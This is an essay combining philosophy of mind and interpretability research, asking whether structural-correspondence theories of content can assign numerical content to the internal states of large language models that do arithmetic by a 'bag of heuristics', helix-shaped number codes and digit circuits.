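# Structural Similarity and Number Content in Networks That Do Arithmetic by Heuristics

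## How shared structure could give a network's number states their content

Structural theories of content are philosophical accounts of how an internal state of an animal or machine can stand for something else. They hold that a set of states represents a set of things partly because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as the distances between dots on a road map mirror the distances between towns. Numbers should suit such a theory, since almost everything we can say about a number concerns its relations to other numbers. Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, are a good test case because many of them do simple arithmetic and researchers can examine their internal states while they do it.

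In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They found that the models use what they call a "bag of heuristics", many small rules of thumb that each slightly raise the score of the answers that fit them, rather than the column method that children learn or a store of memorised answers. One of these rules favours answers from 150 to 180 when the true difference lies in that range. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score because enough of these small increases add up. This leaves open whether anything inside the model stands for 226 or 158, or whether there are only rules of thumb that usually give the right numeral the highest score.

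A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word, a piece of a word or a numeral. In Llama3-8B, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the model produces "158" in one step. A layer is one stage of the processing, which takes in a list of numbers for each token, changes it and passes it on. An activation is the value, or list of values, that part of the network has during a particular prompt. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation determines how strongly it adds its fixed contribution to the layer's output.

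Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for content in the activations rather than in the weights, which are set during training. This seems right for arithmetic, because the weights are the same for every problem, while the activations must differ between 226 - 68 and 226 - 69 for the outputs to differ. Findings about one-step answers do not necessarily apply to larger models that write out their working or call a calculator.

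### What a theory of content has to explain

Cognitive scientists often explain how an animal or a machine manages a task by supposing that something inside it stands for something else, as Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation*. Such explanations leave open what makes something a representation and what gives it the content it has, two questions Shea poses in *Naturalising Representational Content*.

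An answer to the second question has to leave room for error. A state's content determines the conditions under which the state is accurate, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss as truth conditions. If a model's state represents the result of 226 - 68 as 158, the state is accurate, and if it represents the result as 148, the state is in error. If the content of each state were whatever number would make the state correct on that occasion, no state could ever be wrong, and saying that the states represent numbers would add nothing to a description of their causes and effects. Ideally the content is also determinate, meaning that it picks out one candidate and excludes the rivals. For example, it would be 158 rather than "158 or 148", and subtraction rather than some other operation that agrees with subtraction on most prompts.

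### Structural correspondence

The standard example is a rat finding its way around. The hippocampus, a part of the brain, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one particular spot. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that these cells are map-like because cells for adjacent spots have strong excitatory connections and so tend to fire together. The pattern of joint firing among the cells therefore mirrors the pattern of nearness among the spots. One relation is electrical and the other spatial, but only the pattern has to match. On several models of route planning, the rat also uses this match. In these models, the network runs "offline", detached from the rat's current location, and the links among the cells are used to find the shortest route to a goal.

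Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the general definition, following a 2018 formulation by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Take some internal states $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with a relation $V$ among them, and some things in the world with a relation $H$ among those. There is a structural correspondence if some function $f$ maps the states onto the things in such a way that, for every pair of states,

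$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

For numbers, the obvious candidates for $H$ are order and addition. Suppose a network has a hundred distinguishable states, one for each number from 0 to 99. Order carries over if some relation holds between two states exactly when the first state goes with the larger number. The relation could be that the first state lies further than the second along a certain direction in the space of possible activations. Addition carries over if some relation holds among three states exactly when the numbers for the first two add up to the number for the third. The states for 40 and 17 would then stand in that relation to the state for 57 and to no other.

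Artiga lists Chris Swoyer (1991), Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) and William Ramsey (2007) among those who have built accounts of representation on this idea. Swoyer stressed one part of its attraction, which is that shared structure lets one reason about the stand-in and transfer the conclusion to what it stands for. The user of a slide rule, for example, adds two lengths and reads off a product. Ramsey's motive was partly defensive. Maps uncontroversially represent, so a brain mechanism that works the way a map does has a good claim to represent as well, and a much better one than a detector that merely switches on in response to one kind of stimulus.

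### Why a correspondence comes too cheaply

The problem is that correspondences are everywhere. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman made this point in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), against Bertrand Russell's 1927 claim that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions. Newman illustrated sameness of structure with a drawing that has a dot for each person in a group and a line joining the dots of any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group. He then showed that if we know merely that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure, we can infer only how many members it has, because such a relation can be found for any collection with the right number of members.

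The argument also applies to number states. We can match four states of a network, p, q, r and s, with the numbers 1 to 4 in any order, say p with 3, q with 1, r with 4 and s with 2. We can then define a relation by listing the pairs in which it holds: q-s, q-p, q-r, s-p, s-r and p-r. That relation exactly mirrors "less than", and a list of triples can mirror addition in the same way. With a hundred states, there are roughly $10^{158}$ ways to match them one to one with the numbers from 0 to 99, and each has relations that exactly mirror order and addition, even if the network gets every sum wrong.

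Ruling out relations that are only lists of pairs, which Newman called "fictitious", barely helps. He took four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a structure in which a bears the relation to each of the other three and no other pair is related. A list would produce that structure, but so would the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is silly but not fictitious. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, show that this works generally, because a genuine relation with the desired structure in some other collection can be carried back along a one-to-one matching. Alphabetical order can play this role for number states. Suppose ten states are labelled with the digits that trigger them and ranked by the digits' English names. Eight comes first and zero last, so the ranking matches the order of the integers if the state for 8 stands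 for 0, and so on up to the state for 0, which stands for 9.

Russell could have insisted on *important* relations, but Newman thought Russell couldn't say which ones those were, since on Russell's own account all we know about the relations is which things they connect. Newman did allow that claims about structure are informative when they concern a given, definite relation. Researchers studying a network are therefore much better off than Russell, because they can measure the relations among its activations, alter them and see what changes downstream.

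Specifying the relation among internal states doesn't settle what those states refer to because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, several different networks of properties could share one structure. For example, the numbers from 0 to 99 have the same order as the years from 1900 to 1999 or the floors of a 100-story building.

### Exploitation

The usual remedy is to count only those correspondences that the system exploits. In Shea's version, on which Williams draws heavily, later processing must respond systematically to the internal relation $V$, so that the same relation between different pairs of states has the same sort of effect. The external relation $H$ must matter to what the system does, and the match between $V$ and $H$ must help to explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. If the models of route planning are right, the rat's place cells meet these conditions: the processing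 that selects a route responds to joint firing, nearness matters to an animal looking for food, and the rat takes short routes because joint firing corresponds to nearness.

Williams turns this into two tests for language models. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether the relation among the states affects later processing. Williams borrows from Shea an example that fails this test. Neurons in a brain may differ slightly in hue, and under some mapping their relative hues may mirror something in the animal's surroundings, but no process in the brain takes a difference in hue as its input.

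For language models, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on capital cities. At certain layers, the models added a particular vector (a list of numbers) to the activation, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector while the models processed other countries, it changed "China" to "Beijing". Often, though, the right city only moved up the ranking, and in 37% of cases nothing happened. Still, this is the right kind of evidence, because one relation has a similar effect from many starting points. The counterpart for arithmetic would be to take the offset between the states for 10 and 15, add it to the state for some other number, and see whether the output rises by five.

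The second test, *success relevance*, asks whether performance depends on how well the internal structure matches the target. Williams gives the example of a frog's brain in which the distances among activation patterns happen to mirror the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The brain might even be sensitive to the distances among its patterns, but the match would explain nothing about how well the frog does. Researchers can test for success relevance by worsening or improving the match and measuring the effect on performance. Chen and colleagues (2023), whom Williams discusses, did roughly this by pushing the activations for city names away from, or towards, the values that fitted each city's true latitude and longitude. Pushing them away made the models clearly worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little.

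Applying the second test to sums requires deciding what counts as success. For Williams, that depends on how the model was trained. If a model was trained only to predict the next token, its feedback depended on which token came next, not on whether the text was true, so it succeeds by producing probable continuations. Such a model would still succeed by answering "Warsaw" if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. Further training on human ratings can make correctness itself part of the task.

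Any claim that such a model's states represent numbers has a rival. The model may succeed because its states match the patterns of numerals in written text, and their match with the integers may be a by-product. Williams proposes to test such explanations by varying the two matches independently and comparing the effects. This looks feasible in geography, since writers probably pair Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. It will be harder in arithmetic, because most of the sums that people write down are correct, so the patterns in text rarely differ from the facts about the integers.

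### How much use is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether exploitation in this sense is too weak or too strong a requirement. Artiga considers a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound, such as a hunting bat's, and off otherwise. If the cell fires fifty times faster when on, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise, then the cell's two states correspond to the two conditions, and the relation between the states corresponds to the relation between the conditions. The cricket also escapes because the cell is on at the right moments. On a loose reading of "use", this simple detector is therefore a structural representation, as several critics of structural theories have argued.

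Artiga's first repair is to require that the system use the relations between states, not just the individual states. A traveller with a map of Europe relies on the distances between the dots to get from Paris to Berlin, whereas nothing in the cricket depends on how "on" compares with "off". A look-up table for sums would fail this condition even if it had a state for every number and the states lay in perfect order, because the network would go from each pair of states to a stored answer without using the order. Artiga doubts that tightening the definition saves the larger claim that structural representations are a distinctive kind, since the extra conditions may then provide the explanation. The stricter reading is still useful for number states because it separates a network that relies on the order of its states from one that merely has ordered states.

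Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks this ties content too closely to success. Someone who aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to say they have no map. Yetman therefore asks only that a state's information enable robust behaviour concerning the thing represented, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. This matters for arithmetic, where a network may get certain sums wrong in the same way every time. The example is less persuasive for networks, because the map got its content from the people who made it, before anyone misread it. An activation has no such maker, so if success plays no part in fixing its content, something else has to explain why one reading of it is the wrong one.

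### The trouble with an uneven match

Philosophers usually illustrate these accounts with good matches, such as an accurate road map or place cells that cover the whole room, but they don't require a perfect match. In a summary by Lee and Calder (2023) that Williams quotes, success depends on the "degree of structural similarity", and the correspondences that researchers have reported for colours and places in language models are rough. But a map on which every distance is a few per cent out is still clearly a map of one place.

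A bag of heuristics departs from the structure of the integers more unevenly. A neuron that is equally active for every result from 150 to 180 does not put 151 before 179, and a neuron that fires when both operands are odd carries no information about which is larger. Individually, these neurons look a lot like the cricket's detector. Together they usually rank the right numeral first, but they may follow addition closely over some ranges of numbers and badly over others, and high accuracy does not show whether the network used any relation among its number states. A structural theorist could look for the correspondence in the whole collection, or in single neurons over the limited range where each works, or could settle for a score of how good the match is. There may also be no correspondence of the required kind, in which case these theories assign the states no numerical content, however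 often the model answers "158".

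## How many heuristics combine to produce one answer

Which of these options is possible depends on how the model gets to "158". The prompt "226 - 68 =" has four tokens, and Llama3-8B's answer depends on the list of numbers at the last token, the equals sign. That list initially contains nothing about 226 or 68, so the model has to move information about both there before combining it.

### How the operands reach the equals sign

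Each of the model's 32 layers has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, followed by a block of neurons that works on each position separately. To find the parts that matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", stored its activations, and then put one of these into a run on "226 - 68 =". If the swap made 158 much less probable, or 38 much more probable, the part it came from mattered to the answer.

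In Llama3-8B, neurons in the first layer add numerical information to each operand while the two are still separate. One such neuron is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads, in layers 2, 15 and 16, then copy the operator, the second operand and the first operand to the last position. Each head copies from one token only. To test this, the researchers blocked any earlier attention that could have brought other information to that token, and performance did not change. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads in all, and multiplication needs twenty.

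The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the activations at each layer and position. The classifiers were accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards. So the operands arrive separately, and neurons in the second half of the model turn them into an answer.

The parts that matter for a task are together known as a circuit. To find out how much of the behaviour their circuit explained, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over all the arithmetic prompts. They took the score of the correct answer, divided it by the highest score of any token, and called the result NL. It equals 1 when the correct answer is on top. The circuit's "faithfulness" is then

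$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{whole model}) - NL(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that averages replace every part of the model. Faithfulness came to 0.96 on average: 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division. This is high, but it doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the answers right, since an NL slightly below 1 means that some wrong token has the top score. The test also used only prompts that the whole model had answered correctly.

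### How small contributions add up

For a single layer, the output of the block of neurons at the last position is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = \sum_{n} a_n \mathbf{v}_n .$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on this prompt, and $\mathbf{v}_n$ is its fixed contribution, a list of numbers. At the end, the model converts the contents of the last position into a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same conversion to $\mathbf{v}_n$ to see which tokens' scores the neuron raises.

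Neuron 12439 in layer 24 implements the rule for answers from 150 to 180. Nikankin and colleagues call it a *direct* heuristic because its $\mathbf{v}_n$ itself raises the scores of numerals in that range. *Indirect* heuristics respond to one operand and often supply information to later neurons instead of raising an answer's score themselves. For example, one addition neuron in layer 16 is active when an operand is small, but the numerals whose scores it raises most (922, 169 and 322) form no obvious pattern.

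Imprecise neurons can together produce an exact answer, as this simplified, invented example shows. Suppose four neurons are active for 226 - 68, and each adds one point to every number that fits its pattern.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 140 to 170 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
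| 178 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

None of the four neurons is specific to 158, and the first boosts 31 different numbers equally. But 158 is the only number that fits all four patterns, so it scores one point higher than any other. Without the last neuron, it would tie with 168.

The real model has many more neurons, and they vary in strength. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that is about 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. The sets overlap, but roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

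### How neurons get their labels

The researchers defined five types of heuristic after looking at plots of when individual neurons were active. A range heuristic responds when an operand or the result lies in some interval. A modulo heuristic responds to a certain remainder. For example, one subtraction neuron favours multiples of 8, most strongly 192, 384 and 288, so it should contribute little to 158. A pattern heuristic responds to particular digits in particular places, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. The identical-operands heuristic responds when the two operands are equal, and in subtraction it favours 0. Multi-result heuristics, which the researchers defined only for division, favour two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

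To decide whether a neuron implements a heuristic, they counted the prompts that fit the heuristic. Call this number $k$ and the set of prompts $P_H$. They then took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was most active, $P_n$. (For direct heuristics, they also took account of how much the neuron raised the correct answer's score.) The neuron got the label if

$$\frac{|P_H \cap P_n|}{k} \geq 0.6 .$$

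By this rule, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic.

A threshold of 0.6 is fairly lenient. A neuron can get the label "150 to 180" even if up to 40% of the prompts that activate it most have results outside that range. A score of 0.6 is also stronger evidence for some heuristics than for others. About half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron that doesn't respond to evenness would score about 0.5 on that heuristic by chance. For results that end in 8, the chance score is closer to 0.1, so a score of 0.6 is much stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand. Their list of intervals is also coarse. A neuron that fires for second operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

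The 91% depends heavily on how many kinds of heuristic are on the list. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to the 320 most important addition neurons in Llama3-8B, but allowed only labels for the units, tens or hundreds digit of the result. Only 66 neurons got a label. But a classifier trained on the activations of all 320 neurons together identified each of the three digits with over 90% accuracy. The neurons therefore carried information about the digits as a group that most of them did not carry individually in an obvious form.

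Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories by what humans can recognise, and that this may impose human abstractions on the model. They could find no pattern in the unlabelled neurons, but these neurons also affect the answers, and might turn out to implement heuristics too if someone worked out what they respond to. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a label such as "150 to 180" as a neuron's content, since the label is the nearest match on a list that people wrote.

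### Removing and steering neurons

If the labels are roughly right, they should predict which neurons a given prompt depends on. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off every neuron with a certain label, such as "first operand is even", and comparing accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the label with accuracy on 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it generally fell less on the others. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons fail to fire for many of the prompts that fit their label, and because every prompt also draws on several other heuristics.

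For each prompt, they then removed neurons from all the heuristics that fit it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing equally many neurons from heuristics that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true at all the earlier training checkpoints they examined, from about a sixth of the way through training onwards, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced some other method that the model learned first.

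Making a model give a particular wrong answer is stronger evidence than lowering its accuracy, because many kinds of interference can spoil an answer. Du and colleagues did both. Switching off their 320 neurons cut accuracy on sums from 92.0% to 0.3%, while switching off 320 random neurons had no effect. They then tried to change individual digits. To turn 136 into 137, they switched off the 50 neurons most important for results ending in 6, and set the 50 most important for results ending in 7 to their average values for such results. Across all pairs of digits, this method changed the units digit as intended in 81% of cases and the tens digit in 68%, but the hundreds digit in only 39%, even with 100 neurons. Changing the units digit worked less often in two other models, Llama3.2-3B (49%) and Llama3-70B (42%).

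The bag of heuristics also makes mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons contributed less in total to the correct answer's score, because they fired too weakly or favoured the right numeral too little. The difference was slight, and the samples were small. The comparison also leaves out the scores of other answers, and an answer can lose because a competing one scores too high. Du and colleagues offer some support for the idea that errors arise when the scores favour the correct answer too little. They repaired 213 of 388 wrong answers by steering the units digit towards the correct one, although this requires knowing the correct digit in advance.

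These results cover a narrow range of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues used operands from 0 to 300 and results that fit in one token, which means up to about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. On these problems, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J got 23% and 9%. The removal tests used only correctly answered prompts, so for these two older models they cover a small share of the additions and subtractions. The researchers also warn that a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently, because the methods people use depend on handling digits separately.

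### A rough size and an exact last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, combines partial results in a similar way when it adds numbers such as 36 and 59. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe its method as two pathways, one for the approximate size of the result and the other for the units digit. The evidence comes from a second network, which researchers trained to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using more interpretable units called features. They then plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

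On the approximate pathway, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds one for sums near 92. On the exact pathway, features for an operand ending in 9 feed one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds one for sums that end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither pathway has to get the whole number right. The estimate is off by three, but the combined answer is still correct because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are further from 92.

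The feature for "6 plus 9" amounts to one entry in a memorised addition table for single digits. There is a mathematical reason why a network may need such an intermediate step. Suppose that a unit receives a contribution $u(a)$ from the first operand and $w(b)$ from the second, and that it fires when their total is above zero. To detect sums of 5, it has to fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

$$[u(1)+w(4)]+[u(2)+w(3)] = [u(1)+w(3)]+[u(2)+w(4)].$$

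If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one of those on the right must be positive as well, so the unit also fires for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. No unit of this kind can detect a sum directly from the operands. (Neurons in the Llama3 models multiply two such totals together, which loosens the limit.)

Interventions mostly confirm that the pathways are separate. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the exact pathway but left the estimate largely intact, and the model answered 98, with the correct tens digit. The 8 is only weak evidence that the model added 9 to 9, because suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, but this description is not evidence of what its features were doing.

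The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in texts that contain no written sum. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. It is hard to see how a rule about the characters in "36 + 59 =" could do this. The feature seems to handle a relation between two quantities, or at least between their last digits, wherever the quantities come from.

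### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, examined more systematically whether the wording of a problem matters. They gave three Llama models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B) the same calculations, all with answers below 1,000, as symbols, word problems and Python code. Performance varied a good deal with the format. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of the multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

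The neurons varied less across the three formats. For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then looked for neurons that ranked near the top in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as less important ones were included, which suggests that the formats share a core of important neurons and that the others are more specialised. Keeping only the shared neurons preserved almost all of the faithfulness for addition and subtraction when they were drawn from the top 100 to 500 per layer, and knocking them out quickly destroyed it. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. The shared neurons are therefore enough for the late stage of the calculation, but the model still has to extract the operands from the text by other means.

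Naganna and colleagues examined problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With roughly 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. It repaired 80-85% in multiplication and about 90% in division when they transferred from words to symbols, but the results for division were more erratic when they transferred from code. Using the same number of random neurons repaired almost none of the failures. The researchers conclude that the failures arise because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because each format has its own circuit.

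I would separate two claims here.

The transfer shows that the rest of the model responds to these neurons in the same way whatever the format. It doesn't show why the neurons were in the wrong state, because the transferred activations come from layers where the answer is already partly computed and so contain much of the right answer. The model may simply have parsed the word problem incorrectly.

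The neurons also kept similar labels across formats. Naganna and colleagues reused the 0.6 threshold and grouped the labels into families, such as "result range" or "operand pattern". On average, 31% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same families in all three formats. For addition the figure was 54%, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Partial agreement was much higher. For an average pair of formats, 75% of the families a neuron had in either format appeared in both.

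The same neurons do the same job in equations, stories and code, which moderately supports a structural theory. If the states only tracked how numerals follow one another in one kind of text, we would have little reason to expect this overlap. But the answer was a numeral in all three formats, so the states may still represent numerals rather than numbers.

### Digit circuits and learned shortcuts

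Some researchers think the word "bag", which suggests a collection with no order, understates how organized the models are. Baeumel and colleagues argue that Llama3-8B and three other models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, they ran one model on 347 + 231, which makes 578, but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512, which makes 773. Only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573. Over 200 pairs of additions, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

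This is partly a difference of emphasis, since a neuron for results that end in 8 is a pattern heuristic on one account and part of a units circuit on the other. The groups are also large, taking in about 60% of the neurons in each layer on average. The main tests used only sums without carrying, in which each digit of the answer is independent of the others, so they provide little evidence of how the model handles a sum like 36 + 59. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of order, identifying 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum for a different repeating number pattern.

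*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite view, that models learn shortcuts from symbols to symbols and never the operation itself. Deng, Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits, with each digit as a separate token. The models soon got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on digits in the middle dropped to around 10%.

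Their explanation is that some digits have cheap shortcuts. Take a few digits of the two factors and set the rest to zero, which turns $a$ and $b$ into $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$. The quality of the shortcut $s$ for digit $j$ of the product is the proportion of problems for which it gives the right digit:

$$Q(s) = \Pr\big[\text{digit}_j(\tilde a \times \tilde b) = \text{digit}_j(a \times b)\big].$$

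The units digit of 48 × 39 = 1872 depends only on the 8 and the 9, whose product, 72, ends in 2. Multiplying the units digits gives the correct last digit for every pair of factors, so this shortcut has a quality of 1. The 7 in the tens place depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried from 72, so no shortcut that uses only two digits is reliable there. The simplest shortcuts have high quality for the first and last digits of the answer and low quality for the middle digits, and the models' accuracy follows the same pattern.

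The match is suggestive, but Deng and colleagues measured accuracy and did not look inside the models. A network that carried out long multiplication with occasional slips would also do worst on the middle digits, which take the most steps. Their models were also specially trained in multiplication, so the results don't transfer directly to how an ordinary model subtracts 68 from 226. Writing out intermediate steps raised accuracy from 73% with no steps to 98% with an eight-step method based on ancient Egyptian multiplication.

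In another experiment, they trained the same two models on altered rules, such as $a + b + 15$ in place of $a + b$. Adding 1, 15 or 115 to every sum changed the models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The models learned these rules about as easily as they learned addition, so if their states represent addition rather than one of the altered rules, it isn't because addition is easier to learn.

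## How number codes are arranged in the same models, and how they fail

The activations that the heuristic neurons draw on follow a fairly regular pattern, although the neurons themselves look like a patchwork. The activations for 8, 18 and 28 have something in common, which makes it much easier to build a neuron that responds to operands ending in 8. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that models represent numbers partly through components that rise and fall like waves as the number increases. Slow waves encode the number's approximate size, and fast ones encode properties such as whether it is even.

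### A line and several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned this into a formula. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for an operand $a$ as

$$h(a) \approx C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big].$$

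The first entry of $B(a)$ grows steadily with the number, which gives a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and this position goes round once every $T$ steps as the number increases. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a "generalized helix". The matrix $C$ holds fitted coefficients that map these nine quantities into the model's much larger activation space.

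Adding along a line requires great precision, which may be why a model that has a line also needs circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 and got an almost perfect fit ($R^2 = 0.997$). They then added numbers by adding their positions on this line and choosing the nearest answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Goodfire, in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, suggests that small circles make up for the imprecision of large ones. For example, 17 is very close to 16 and 18 on the circle with period 100, but opposite both on the circle with period 2.

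To test whether the model uses the helix, which a good fit alone doesn't show, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. In a run on 12 + 30, for example, they swapped in the activation for 45 from a run on 45 + 30 and measured how much the score for 75 rose. They then repeated this with the helix formula's value for 45. Across 100 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, the average rise was 8.34 points with the real activation, 7.21 with the helix (86% as much), 6.13 with the nine directions in which the activations varied most, and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial.

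In a control that bears on Newman's problem, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the helix ran through them in a random order. The fitted values then no longer had a useful effect on the answer. As Newman showed, a shuffled matching still has some relation that mirrors the order of the integers, but the model's later layers don't respond to it.

The helix leaves 14% of the effect on addition unexplained, and more on some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplies a number by 1.5 or solves "x - a = 0", the helix recovers only about two thirds of the effect of the real activation. The pattern also breaks at 100, where the activations jump to what seems a different region. The numbers the model can handle therefore do not all lie on a single smooth structure.

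Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, in which adding 5 means turning around a circle by the angle for 5, as a clock's hand does. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for $a+b$, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for numerals. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons with values computed from fitted lines and waves. This preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

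The evidence is weakest for the middle step, combining the two helices. A network could do this using identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where GPT-J does so. The helix for $a+b$ also explains less in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and they think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified method.

### Where the circles come from

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a strong wave in a model's activations is not reliable evidence that the model has learned remainders, such as the remainder when a number is divided by 10, although researchers have often treated it as such. They found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

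Their proof places each number from 0 to 99 on a line, at a position equal to $A$ times its last digit plus $B$ times its tens digit. If $B$ is tiny, the numbers ending in 7 form a tight cluster. If $B$ equals $A$, 17 lands on the same spot as 8. The strength of the wave with period 10 depends only on $A$, so it is the same in both cases, but only the first arrangement lets a later process read off the last digit.

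The same difference appears in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, then trained simple classifiers to read remainders from the models' vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. They scored the classifiers from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, the classifiers scored 96 for remainders after division by 2, 64 for division by 5 and 85 for division by 10. For an LSTM, an older design, they scored at chance, even though its vectors had a stronger wave with period 10.

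Usable circles also seem to depend on how numbers occur alongside words and other numbers in the training text. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another, the transformer's score for period 10 fell from 85 to 29. When they drew every number at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The waves remained after both changes.

Training on addition can also produce them, but only in some conditions. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the models read in groups of three. Each group of the answer is then a sum with any thousands removed, so 640 + 725 gives 365 and a carry. These models developed nearly perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Models trained on sums in which every number was a single token did not develop these codes, and what they learned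 varied with the training method and the random starting point. Llama's circles are therefore unlikely to come from training on one-token sums, and ordinary text or longer sums are better candidates.

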